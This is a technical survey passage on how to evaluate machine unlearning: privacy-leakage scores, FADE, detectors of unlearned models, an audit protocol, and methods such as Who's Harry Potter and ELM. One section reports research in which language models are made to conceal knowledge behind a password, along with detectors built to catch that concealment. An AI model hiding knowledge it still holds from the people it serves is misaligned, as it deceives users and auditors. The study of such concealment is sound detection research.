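In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) moved from short invented biographies to longer real texts. They fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model on BBC news articles and another on the Harry Potter books and related material. For each, they also made a retrained model by fine-tuning without the forget set.

Their privacy-leakage score uses membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. The method they chose, Min-K% Prob, looks at the tokens in a passage that the model found least probable. A memorised passage contains few surprises, so even these tokens have fairly high probabilities. The experimenter computes this statistic for forget-set passages and for held-out passages that no model trained on, then calculates how well it separates the two groups. The result, called the AUC, is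 here the probability that a random forget-set passage looks *less* familiar to the model than a random held-out one. The score compares this figure with the retrained model's:

$$\text{PrivLeak} = 100 \times \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

On the news articles, the retrained model's AUC was 0.47, close to the 0.5 that means no separation. The original model scored −99.8 because almost every forget-set article ranked as more familiar than the held-out ones. NPO with ordinary training on the retain set scored 105.8 out of a possible 113 or so, which means the forget-set articles must have ranked as less familiar than the held-out ones nearly every time. The two sets were therefore almost as easy to tell apart as before unlearning, but in the opposite direction.

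A score near zero doesn't prove that an unlearned model resembles a never-trained one. Plain gradient ascent scored 5.2 on the news articles, just outside the ±5 that Lee and colleagues accept, but it had destroyed the model, whose answers had no overlap with the correct ones even for retained articles. Membership inference can't tell passages apart if the model assigns them all equally low probability. An AUC of 0.5 could also result from a model that assigns far too high a probability to half of the forget set and far too low a probability to the other half.

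*GROM* (2026) reports a score of −3.80 on the news data for its own method, while NPO and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set, score above 100. *EvoMU* (2026) cautions that Min-K% Prob can depend on the choice of test passages and vary a lot between random samples, so differences of a few points are too small to take seriously, but the gap that *GROM* reports is large enough.

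MUSE has two other scores for the forget set. For verbatim memorisation, the experimenter gives the model the start of a passage and computes the ROUGE overlap between its continuation and the real one. For knowledge memorisation, the experimenter asks questions about the text and computes the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. MUSE lists the retrained model's results for reference, but neither formula uses them, and lower always counts as better. Both scores are designed around what a data owner would want, which is a model that neither copies the text nor answers questions about it. They therefore measure the model against an absolute standard, and not whether anyone could detect its past training.

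The retrained models do not meet these demands perfectly:

| News articles | Verbatim overlap | Knowledge overlap | Privacy leakage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 |

An unlearned model can match a retrained model on one average and still differ greatly on another measure. The unlearning method Who's Harry Potter subtracts the predictions of a model given extra training on the forget set. The resulting model's verbatim overlap almost matched the retrained model's, but its privacy leakage was close to the maximum.

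*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) scores a method by the fraction of the distance it covers from the original model's result to the retrained model's. This improves on scores that leave out the retrained model, but the measure is capped at 1, so a method that overshoots still gets a perfect score. Gradient ascent would get a 1 for its verbatim score of zero, even though the retrained model scores 20.8.

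### The NeurIPS competition: hundreds of retrained models

With small classifiers, researchers can get much closer to the formal definition. The unlearning competition at the 2023 NeurIPS machine-learning conference used a network that guesses people's age group from photographs. Entrants had to make it unlearn some people's pictures, about 2% of the training data. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) describe in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* how the organisers estimated $\varepsilon$, which limits how much more likely any outcome can be after unlearning than after retraining without those pictures, or the reverse.

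The organisers trained 512 models without the forget set. They then ran each entrant's algorithm 512 times, always starting from the same original model. For every forgotten photograph, this produced 512 numbers from unlearned models and 512 from retrained ones, each a rescaled version of the model's confidence in the correct age group. An automated attacker tried many rules for telling the two groups apart. Some rules used a single cut-off, and others used a pair of cut-offs to catch distributions with similar centres but different spreads. If a rule mistakes a fraction $a$ of the unlearned models for retrained ones and a fraction $b$ of the retrained models for unlearned ones, then

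$$\hat\varepsilon = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-a}{b},\ \log\frac{1-\delta-b}{a}\right\}$$

A rule that is wrong 10% of the time in each direction gives an estimate of 2.2 when $\delta$ is zero. The organisers took the largest estimate for each photograph, converted it to points that halve each time the estimate rises by 0.5, and averaged the points over the forget set. They then lowered the score of any algorithm that made the classifier less accurate than retraining would.

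With 512 models of each kind, the smallest error rate above zero is 1/512, so this procedure cannot produce a finite estimate of $\varepsilon$ above about 6.2. The organisers treated perfect separation as an infinite $\varepsilon$. Using one original model also seems to have put a fairly deterministic entry at a disadvantage, because its score rose when Triantafillou and colleagues repeated the evaluation with many original models. This fuller version uses 1,024 new models of each kind in each of 20 repetitions, which takes more than 20,000 retrained classifiers.

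Averaging can hide a few people whose photographs remain easy to identify. Triantafillou and colleagues considered scoring each algorithm by its worst photograph instead, but they feared this would be too pessimistic, and many algorithms scored alike on it. Since each person has a right to deletion, the worst case still seems worth reporting alongside the average.

In the competition, a simpler metric, the accuracy gap, was also a poor substitute for the competition score. Many papers judge a method by this gap, which is how far its accuracy on the forgotten data is from that of retrained models. The competition's retrained classifiers labeled 85.6% of the forgotten photographs correctly, and several methods with similar gaps from that figure had very different scores.

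Retraining a large language model hundreds of times is impractical, so Maini and colleagues used only one never-trained model. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that an evaluation requiring far more compute than retraining defeats the purpose of unlearning, unless its results also hold for new forget sets.

### FADE: comparing the answers models actually give

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, show that metrics based on prepared answers can be badly misleading. They used gradient ascent to remove two TOFU authors from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Forget quality, which they report as a logarithm with 0 as the ideal, rose from −20.73 to −5.03. Yet the model still recited answers from the forget set word for word, including that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When Cho and colleagues replaced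 the paraphrased answers used in the metric with the original ones, forget quality dropped to −31.05.

A score of −5.03 still fails the 0.05 threshold, but it shows great progress where there had been almost none. The paraphrases that Maini and colleagues adopted to avoid inflated probabilities had also hidden the memorised wording.

Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence (FADE) uses the models' own responses instead. With $p_N$ for the never-trained model and $p_U$ for the unlearned one, it is

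$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_N}\left[\log\frac{p_N(y\mid x)}{p_U(y\mid x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_U}\left[\log\frac{p_U(y\mid x)}{p_N(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Each half is a KL divergence, and the sum is zero only if the two models give every answer the same probability. To estimate it, Cho and colleagues sample 100 answers per question from each model, without the usual techniques for favouring likely tokens. They compute the log-probability of every answer under both models and average the differences. Because sampling noise can make the estimate of either half slightly negative, they take the absolute value of each before adding them.

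The first half is large when the unlearned model would almost never give the answers that a never-trained model gives. One TOFU question asks what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father does for a living. A never-trained model's most likely guess was "a professional videographer", with a probability of about 30%. After training on refusals, the unlearned model gave that answer a probability of less than one in a million, and after NPO the probability was far lower.

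The second half is large when the unlearned model generates text that a never-trained model would not. The refusal-trained model sometimes output that its understanding did not cover the subject, an answer that was far less probable under the never-trained model. The model unlearned with gradient ascent repeated the word "narratives", which was also very unlike a never-trained model.

To allow for training randomness, Cho and colleagues used the FADE between three never-trained models with different seeds as a baseline. None of the five unlearning methods they tested on TOFU came close to this baseline. FADE often levelled off far above it with NPO and refusal training. With gradient ascent and gradient difference, FADE increased during unlearning, so the models moved further from the never-trained one.

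Model utility covers only material that the model should keep, so it can miss gibberish that appears only on the removed topic. Inverted hinge loss, which lowers the probability of the correct next token and raises that of its closest rival, had nearly ideal forget quality and good utility when used to remove twenty authors. But when asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, the model just repeated "the".

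### Image models that are wrong in the same way

Cho and colleagues found something similar in the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. They fine-tuned it on pictures in many artistic styles and applied four unlearning methods to the styles of Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh, one at a time. They also trained models that never saw any of the three. The usual metric for this task is the share of generated images that a separate classifier does not assign to the removed style.

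When asked for a Monet, the never-trained models produced images in a recognisable but incorrect style, with a mixture of red and blue watercolours. Models trained with different seeds made much the same mistake. Two of the unlearning methods instead produced images with hardly any style, which the classifier counted as 98% to 100% successful. An observer could notice that the model produces such images only when asked for certain painters.

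FADE separated these cases. For the Van Gogh style, it was 1.92 between two never-trained models and 108.2 between the original model and a never-trained one. Unlearning raised it to between 149.2 and 327.8, and all four methods raised it on all three styles. For images, FADE is an approximation based on how well each model removes added noise, because an image's exact probability would take too much computation to calculate.

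FADE also has no upper limit, which makes large values hard to interpret. A model that gives some answers almost no probability can have a very large score, and longer answers add more terms to the sum. If an observer can already recognise the original model from a single response, an increase from 100 to 300 makes no practical difference to detection. The increase in distance after unlearning is therefore strong evidence that these methods move models further from the never-trained one, but weaker evidence that they make the models easier to detect.

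### Improvements from 2026

Several papers from 2026 address parts of these problems. *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for testing image classifiers, reports the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the unlearned and retrained models. This compares each model's output probabilities with the average of the two and ranges from 0 for identical outputs to 1 for completely different ones, so extreme probabilities cannot dominate it. *SUPREME* also measures how often the two models make the same prediction, so shared mistakes count as agreement, whereas accuracy would count them only as errors.

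*Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (2026) converts the KL divergence between the unlearned and retrained models into the minimum number of queries an observer needs to tell them apart. For an error rate of one in a thousand, that minimum is roughly $6.9$ divided by the divergence, or about 69 independent forget-set queries at a divergence of 0.1 and 138 at 0.05. This is easier to interpret than a p-value because it gives the amount of evidence an observer must collect. Above a divergence of 6.9, the bound no longer rules out detection from a single response.

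Other researchers have tested the metrics themselves. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) scores 12 metrics on two groups of small Llama models, one that learned the target knowledge and one that did not. A good metric should separate the two groups and change little after harmless alterations, such as storing the weights at lower precision. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) runs similar tests for models that handle both images and text, checking 13 metrics for separation and 11 for robustness. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) still uses forget quality but reports three other measures alongside it, citing earlier evidence that no single metric is both faithful and robust.

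These tests check whether a metric can detect remaining knowledge. A model that had lost the knowledge and refused every question about it could score well on such a metric and still be easy to tell from a never-trained model that guesses.

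## Using detectors to test whether unlearning shows

A researcher can train a classifier to recognise unlearned models instead of designing a metric by hand. The researcher collects responses from unlearned models and from a comparison group, labels each response with its source, trains the classifier on most of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. With equal numbers from both groups, guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a good unlearning method should keep the accuracy close to that. The total variation distance between the two groups' responses sets the highest accuracy any detector can reach. A real detector may fall short of that limit, so its accuracy is only a lower bound on what an observer could achieve. How to interpret the accuracy also depends on which models are in the comparison group.

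### Unlearned models against their originals

Chen and colleagues built detectors for four chat models with 7 to 34 billion weights: Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B. They used RMU or NPO to remove the hazardous knowledge that WMDP tests, then gave each unlearned model and its original the same prompts. These included WMDP questions, which were related to the removed content, and unrelated prompts from MMLU and UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations.

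One kind of detector used only the text of a response. A language model converted the text into a list of numbers, which a small neural network then classified. The other kind used the pre-logit activations, the last activations before the model computes its logits. Anyone who downloads a model can read these activations, but users of a hosted chatbot usually cannot.

NPO was easy to detect. On Zephyr-7B, the text detector was right 99% to 100% of the time, even on unrelated prompts. RMU was harder to detect from text. On MMLU prompts, the text detector's accuracy was 54% for Zephyr-7B and 96% for Yi-34B. When detection used activations, accuracy for RMU on unrelated prompts was generally above 90%.

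The results also depended on the detector's own training data. These are the accuracies for RMU with text responses:

| Model and detector training | WMDP | MMLU | UltraChat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B, half WMDP and half MMLU | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WMDP only | 95.5% | 51.8% | 55.2% |
| Yi-34B, half WMDP and half MMLU | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% |

A detector trained only on WMDP responses can rely on the incoherent answers that unlearned models often give to hazardous questions. Its accuracy falls almost to chance on other prompts, where the models don't give such answers.

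Even the 54% detection accuracy for Zephyr-7B may not protect the developer, because it applies to a single response. If the detector is right 54% of the time on both models, a majority vote over 625 independent responses is right about 98% of the time.

Chen and colleagues looked for the location of the trace by measuring activations on unrelated prompts along the direction in which they varied most. With NPO, the unlearned Yi-34B differed from the original in its final layer. With RMU, the shift appeared in layer 13 but not in the final layer. RMU's retain loss is supposed to keep activations on other text unchanged, but this result suggests it does so only approximately.

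Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to detect. The evidence is weak, since the four models come from different developers and differ in much more than size.

### Why separation from the original is not failure

These accuracies do not prove that unlearning failed, since an unlearned model should differ from its original on the removed content. The results on unrelated prompts seem to be stronger evidence of failure, but a never-trained model would probably also differ from the original on those prompts in many small details of wording, and a detector might tell the two apart just as easily. Chen and colleagues had no never-trained model to check this with.

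An observer who has the original model may be able to recover the deleted data as well as detect its removal. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack that extracts it by comparing the original model's logits with those of a model retrained from scratch without the data.

A detector trained on a single pair of models may also just learn to tell those two sets of weights apart, whatever the reason for the difference. Some results count against this explanation. Activation detectors trained on Zephyr, Qwen or Yi worked reasonably well on the other models, though the one trained on Llama transferred poorly. RMU therefore seems to leave some traces that several models share. But the comparison models were all originals, so harmless fine-tuning might trigger the same detectors.

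### The missing control

To test whether a method meets the definition of unlearning, the experimenter has to train the detector to distinguish unlearned models from models never trained on the content. Each group needs several models trained with different random seeds. With only one model in each group, the detector could reach 100% accuracy by learning accidental features of the two training runs, such as frequent use of a certain opening phrase. The experimenter also has to test the detector on models that were absent from its training data, because it could still recognise those features in the same models' responses to new prompts.

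Three unlearned models and three that never learned the content are too few for a firm result. Six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the true split has a one in ten chance of being the easiest for the detector to learn even if unlearning left no trace. With five models of each kind there are 126 splits, and the chance drops below 1%. Collecting more responses from the same six models does not lower the one in ten chance.

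Two further comparisons help interpret the detector's accuracy. The same detector, trained to distinguish two groups of models that were never trained on the content, should be about 50% accurate. If it does better, the set-up is leaking information about which group a model belongs to. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) includes a check of this kind for its text-based detectability score, and a retrained model scores about 0.5, which indicates no separation. The experimenter can also fine-tune some of the original models on the retain set without removing anything. If the detector flags these models too, it is probably reacting to the extra training rather than the removal.

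### Retrained image classifiers

Research on small image classifiers has come much closer to this control. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, trained 256 classifiers on random halves of the CIFAR-10 photographs and unlearned 40 different forget sets from each. For every photograph in the class they studied, they had 128 models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it.

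Their detector works on one photograph at a time. It fits a bell curve to the models' rescaled confidence in the correct label, once for the unlearned group and once for the never-trained group. For a new model with confidence $o$, the estimated probability that it unlearned the photograph is

$$p = \frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_U,\sigma_U^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_U,\sigma_U^2)+\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_N,\sigma_N^2)}$$

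where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the bell curve, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation in the unlearned ($U$) or never-trained ($N$) group. If the two curves coincide, $p$ is always one half.

A detector with a separate rule for each photograph generally did better than a simpler attack that uses one rule for all of them. A confidence of 90% may be ordinary for a clear picture of a dog and suspicious for a blurry one, and a single rule can't account for that difference. The simpler attack was right more than 78% of the time before unlearning and less than 55% after the two best methods, so using it alone could make unlearning look more successful than it was. Hayes and colleagues also found that two leading methods made more than half of the *retained* examples easier to identify as training data, so a test limited to the forget set can miss harm to other people's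 privacy.

*Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) studies the removal of a whole class of images from a classifier. A coin toss decides whether the detector receives an unlearned classifier or one retrained without the class, and the detector has to guess which it received. The most useful clue is the kind of mistake the classifier makes. A classifier retrained without automobiles usually labels them as trucks, whereas many unlearning methods only stop the classifier from using the label "automobile".

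To measure this, they first set a cut-off on the classifier's truck score that separates trucks from the other remaining classes. They then counted how many automobile photographs fell on the truck side. In a second test, they trained a detector on predictions from three unlearned and three retrained classifiers, using the method of Hayes and colleagues. The table shows both results for CIFAR-10:

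| Method | Automobiles that pass as trucks | Accuracy of the second detector |
|---|---:|---:|
| Retraining | 90.1% | 50% (ideal) |
| Fine-tuning | 76.7% | 72.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 17.1% | 84.5% |
| SCRUB | 9.7% | 71.9% |
| SalUn | 6.5% | 97.5% |
| TREW | 83.6% | 71.1% |

SCRUB pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's, and SalUn adjusts only the weights most relevant to the forget set. In tests across all the CIFAR-10 classes, both brought accuracy on the removed class to zero or near zero. SCRUB scores about as well as TREW on the second detector, but the truck test detects it easily, so a method that does well against one detector may fail badly against another.

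TREW is the method that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues propose. It takes the original classifier's probabilities $p(y \mid x)$, drops the removed class $f$ and shifts the rest towards similar classes:

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta s_y}}{\sum_{j\neq f} p(j \mid x)\,e^{\beta s_j}}$$

Here $s_y$ is the similarity between class $y$ and the removed class, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the shift. The classifier is then trained to give these probabilities for the removed images. TREW's good result on the truck test partly follows from its design, because it targets the pattern that the test measures. The second detector is a more independent check, and it still scored 67.7% against the best variant of TREW. That score is clearly above chance, though with three models on each side it is quite uncertain.

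### Concealed knowledge and damaged fluency

Detectors of unlearned language models may achieve high accuracies because they recognise damaged writing. Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) raise this objection to Chen and colleagues' study in *Seamless Deception*. In their own experiments, they made Llama (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Gemma (12 billion) models hide knowledge they still had about one of five topics, such as athletes or wars, unless the user supplied a password. They fine-tuned some models to do this, using methods that included gradient ascent and direct preference optimization (DPO), the technique from which NPO derives. They instructed others through the prompt alone, without changing their weights.

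The detector, a one-billion-parameter Llama model, was given only short stories that the models wrote on unrelated subjects. In the harder test, it was trained on different models and hidden topics from those it was tested on. It still detected fine-tuned concealment more than 95% of the time, but it mostly missed concealment by instruction. Its accuracy on concealment by instruction was at most 73% even when it was trained on the same model's outputs.

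Ashok and colleagues compared each model with its honest original, which also contains knowledge about athletes. The experiment therefore tests whether concealment can be detected, but it cannot be used to distinguish concealed knowledge from absent knowledge. That would require a third group of models that never learned the topic.

The evidence for the fluency explanation is mixed. Stories from the fine-tuned models had a mean perplexity of 5.57, against 4.01 for the instructed models, and were more repetitive, averaging 228 distinct three-word sequences against 314. Damage to the writing probably explains much of why DPO was easy to detect, and it may also explain why NPO was detectable in Chen and colleagues' study. But concealment by instruction did not make the writing worse, and detectors still caught it in some of the smaller models. The detection of RMU is also hard to explain this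 way. On unrelated prompts, the perplexity of Yi-34B's answers was nearly the same before and after RMU, yet the text detector was right 96% of the time. An experimenter could test the explanation directly by matching the two groups of responses for perplexity and repetition before training the detector.

Model size did not affect how well detectors identified DPO in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Concealment by instruction became harder to detect as the models grew. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, detectors did no better than chance, even when they were trained on the same model's outputs. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' findings, since RMU changes the weights and an instruction does not. It is only weak evidence that the large models left no trace, because the failed detectors gave every response the same label. A different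 kind of detector might have learned to tell the responses apart.

### A trace left on purpose

*ForgetMark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the trace that unlearning leaves as a mark of ownership. The owner picks 100 secret questions that the model answers confidently, then combines gradient ascent on those answers with ordinary training on other data. To check whether someone has copied the model, the owner asks the suspect model the same questions and counts how often it gives the old answer a probability below one in a thousand. All the questions passed this check on the marked models, while average accuracy on 18 ordinary tasks fell only from 64.0% to 63.1%.

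The mark works because gradient ascent overshoots. It lowered the probability of the old answers to about $10^{-17}$, whereas an unrelated Llama model assigned an average probability of 0.38 to answers chosen in the same way. An observer who has the right questions can therefore recognise the marked model without access to the original model.

Further fine-tuning weakens the mark. The share of questions that passed fell to 87% after 1,000 steps, 61% after 5,000 and 23% after 20,000. But a developer could not safely use fine-tuning to hide an ordinary removal, because the suppressed answers become likely again as the mark fades.

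### A protocol

A convincing test is affordable for TOFU:

1. State what the observer can see. One detector should use only sampled text, and another should also have the weights and activations. The difference can be enormous. Deepak, Mou and colleagues, in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, identified forget-set examples with up to 99% accuracy, but in an earlier report on the same project Mou found that attacks based only on the model's loss barely beat chance.
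2. Compare unlearned models with never-trained ones. Give every model its own seed and repeat the test with several random choices of authors to remove, so that one unusual author cannot decide the result. Sarmasarkar and colleagues randomise the forget set in this way for every run of their audit.
3. Use prompts about the removed authors, the remaining authors and unrelated subjects, and report each group separately. Include the answers that the original had memorised most strongly, since *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that random samples understate the leakage.
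4. Give the detector 400 responses from each held-out model and let it make one guess per model. The number of models then sets the precision. If it guesses right on exactly half of them, the experimenter needs about 70 held-out models to be 95% confident that its true accuracy is below 60%, and about 270 for a limit of 55%.
5. Fix the pass mark in advance, for example an upper confidence limit of 60%. The same detector should score about 50% on two groups of never-trained models and should easily separate originals from never-trained models. If it cannot do the latter, it is too weak for a pass to count.

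As with forget quality, a non-significant difference in a small experiment should not count as a pass. A fixed limit on the distance between models, on the other hand, can be too strict. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) first used a limit of 0.5 nats for damage to retained facts. Even before any unlearning, the trained model met that limit in only 4 of 45 test settings. Rebuilding the never-trained model three times gave a more realistic tolerance, between 0.82 and 2.92 nats depending on the setting.

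If a method passes, that shows only that the detectors in the test did not detect the unlearning for that observer and those prompts. Hayes and colleagues showed how a weak attack can make unlearning look private. Du, Wang and colleagues report in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* that a stricter audit still detects unlearned texts with very high confidence. Researchers who report a pass should therefore release the models so that others can repeat the test with stronger detectors.

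## Training a model to be fluent but ignorant

The most noticeable trace of unlearning is writing that breaks down whenever the removed topic comes up. Several methods therefore aim for fluent ignorance: coherent, relevant answers that show no knowledge of the removed content. A developer who can't afford to train a model without that content needs another source for the training target. Most of the methods below build the target from the original model by changing its prompt, input text or internal settings.

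### Why the answers turn to gibberish

RMU trains the model to replace its activations on hazardous text with one fixed, meaningless signal. Dang and colleagues worked out what the later layers do with that signal. They assume that the training succeeded, so that at the chosen layer every token of a forget-set text has the activations $cu + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small random error. If $g$ is the computation in the remaining layers and $W$ is the final step that produces the logits, then the logits for the next token are approximately

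$$W g(cu) + W\,\nabla g(cu)^{\top}\epsilon$$

The first term is the same for every prompt and the second is noise, so a question about a virus and a question about a toxin lead to nearly the same logits. The model's output depends mostly on how its later layers react to an arbitrary vector they never received in pretraining.

Dang and colleagues measured how unsure the model becomes, because the formula alone can't predict it: the size of the noise depends on layers that are too complicated to analyse. They gave Zephyr-7B the biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, generated 30 tokens for each and recorded the largest logit at every step. After RMU these values tended to be lower, which indicates less confidence in the chosen token. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, scales the random target to the size of the original activations. It removed more knowledge, lowering accuracy on the biology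 questions to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for RMU. But the target was still a random direction, so nothing in the method would make the answers more coherent.

Gradient ascent produces gibberish for a different reason. It makes the forget-set token less probable without specifying what should replace it. Suppose a model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the first should be forgotten. If the logits could move freely, a small step of gradient ascent would lower the first logit in proportion to 0.30 and raise the other two in proportion to 0.20 and 0.10. The second token's logit rises the most, so repeated steps concentrate probability on that token.

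*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) describes two problems with unlearning by gradient ascent. If gradient ascent makes "Ron" less likely as the name of Harry Potter's best friend, the model switches to "Hermione", which also comes from the books. Gradient ascent can also damage the model's grasp of ordinary language. When a forget-set sentence reads "Hello. My name is Harry", penalising the last word mostly teaches the model to misunderstand "my name is".

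*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how widely models spread their probability over possible first tokens when answering WMDP biology questions. After gradient ascent or NPO, the models concentrated their probability on a few tokens, some of them rare or irrelevant. These methods can therefore make a model give a wrong token very high probability, which fits the endless repetitions they often cause. RMU instead leaves a model with no high-probability token.

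### Who's Harry Potter

Eldan and Russinovich tried to avoid both problems by giving the model a replacement for each token. For every position in the books, they asked what a model that had never read them would predict next. They had no such model, so they estimated its predictions in two ways and combined the results.

The first way starts by making the model *more* familiar with the books. They trained Llama-2-7B further on the novels and on synthetic discussions of them, which produced a "reinforced" model that brings up Harry Potter at the slightest hint. Given "His best friends were", for instance, it continues with Ron and Hermione even though the prompt never mentions the books. Any token whose logit rose during this extra training is probably specific to Harry Potter, so they lowered its logit in the original model:

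$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,\max\big(0,\ v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{original}}\big)$$

Here each $v$ is a list of logits, one per possible token, and $\alpha$ is 5. The subtraction fails when the extra training only changes the order of two names from the books. If the reinforced model shifts from "Ron" to "Hermione", the formula penalises "Hermione" and leaves "Ron" even further ahead. The subtraction also does little where the original model was already almost certain of the name.

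The second way replaces the names in the text. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 expressions particular to the books and suggested a generic substitute for each, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch. Eldan and Russinovich ran the original model on the text with these substitutions and used its predictions as training labels for the text without them. The model would thus learn to continue "Harry Potter studies" as it would for a boy with an ordinary name. But a sentence in which Harry introduces himself could also teach the model to continue with "my name is Jon". To prevent this, they left repeated names out of the loss and lowered the probability of substitutes that had already appeared.

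The final training took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for Llama's pretraining. Afterwards the model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director, and said his best friends were a talking cat and a dragon. On 300 test prompts, a score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007. The subtraction alone left most of the familiarity, while the substitutes alone could match the final score but did more damage to general ability.

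The model retained some knowledge of Harry Potter. When asked for famous fictional schools, it listed Hogwarts but attributed it to an invented series about "Harry Hex". It also retained the wizarding world's insult for people with non-magical parents. Multiple-choice questions later revealed much more. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model still answered 58.6% of questions about Harry Potter correctly, compared with 66.4% for the original Llama and 25% for guessing. Its writing was as fluent as the original's, but the method had removed little of the knowledge.

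It is also unclear which never-trained model the method imitates. Eldan and Russinovich wanted to remove the novels, but note that their procedure may also remove what the model learned from Wikipedia's article about them. A model trained on everything except the novels would still learn from the rest of the web that Harry Potter is a fictional wizard, so calling him a British actor would be a trace of unlearning, however natural the sentence sounds.

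### Erasure of Language Memory

Gandikota and colleagues propose Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) and three standards for judging it. Innocence means that the model has lost the knowledge, so no one can find it by asking questions, attacking the model or examining its activations. Specificity means that unrelated abilities survive. The first version of their paper, from October 2024, defines seamlessness as not drawing attention to what was erased, so the model should still write fluently when a prompt concerns that topic. This is weaker than indistinguishability, because a model can avoid obvious damage and still differ from one that never learned the topic.

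ELM gets its target by running the original model with two different introductions. One, $c_-$, presents the text as the work of an expert on the dangerous topic, and the other, $c_+$, presents it as the work of a novice. Tokens that the expert introduction makes more likely probably carry expert knowledge. With $\pi_0$ for the original model and $x$ for the text so far, the target probability of the next token $t$ is

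$$p_{\text{target}}(t \mid x) \propto \pi_0(t \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_0(t \mid c_+, x)}{\pi_0(t \mid c_-, x)}\right)^{\eta}$$

Here $\propto$ means that the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the change. By Bayes' rule, the ratio also measures how much more the token suggests a novice than an expert, so the original model in effect classifies its own text.

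Suppose that only three tokens are possible. Token A is the expert's answer, and the other two are vaguer:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original probability | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| With the expert introduction | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| With the novice introduction | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Novice divided by expert | 0.33 | 5.71 | 10.00 |
| Target at strength 1 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Target at strength 2 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
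| Target at strength 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

At strength 1, the products are 0.233, 1.143 and 1.000, and dividing each by their sum of 2.376 gives the target probabilities. The probability of the expert's answer falls from 70% to 10%, and the difference moves to tokens to which the model already assigned some probability, so the result can remain readable.

At higher strengths the ratio outweighs the original probabilities, so token C becomes the most likely at strength 10 even though both the original model and the novice introduction favour B. Gandikota and colleagues used a strength of 500 in their main experiments, where the formula, taken literally, puts nearly all the probability on the token with the highest ratio, even if that token is very unlikely under both introductions. They acknowledge that ELM's text sometimes lacks coherence and suggest that the change in probabilities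 may be too aggressive, which the arithmetic supports.

Three losses train the model. Each uses cross-entropy (CE), which is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the target's:

- The erase loss moves the model's predictions on forget-set texts towards $p_{\text{target}}$.
- The retain loss keeps its predictions on other texts close to those of the original model.
- The fluency loss covers text that follows a forget-set prompt. The developer first generates a continuation $y$ by sampling from the target distribution, then trains the model on that continuation but not on the prompt:

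$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fluency}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget set}}\left[\sum_{t=2}^{T}\text{CE}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\ p_{\text{target}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The erase loss alone trains the model only on positions inside real technical documents. But once the model starts answering a question, it has to continue its own much less expert writing, and the fluency loss trains it to do this. The total loss is a weighted sum of the three losses. Gandikota and colleagues use it to train small add-on matrices in layers 4 to 7, because training all the weights of those layers reduced Zephyr-7B's MMLU score to 45.2%.

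To measure seamlessness, they gave each model WMDP questions without the answer options, let it write up to 500 tokens, and computed the perplexity of the text under a different model, Llama-3.1-8B:

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | MMLU | Perplexity of answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 64.4% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
| RMU | 30.5% | 57.5% | 24.8 |
| ELM | 29.7% | 56.6% | 10.9 |
| ELM without the fluency loss | 27.6% | 55.7% | 29.8 |
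| ELM with random Wikipedia text for fluency training | 29.8% | 56.6% | 13.1 |

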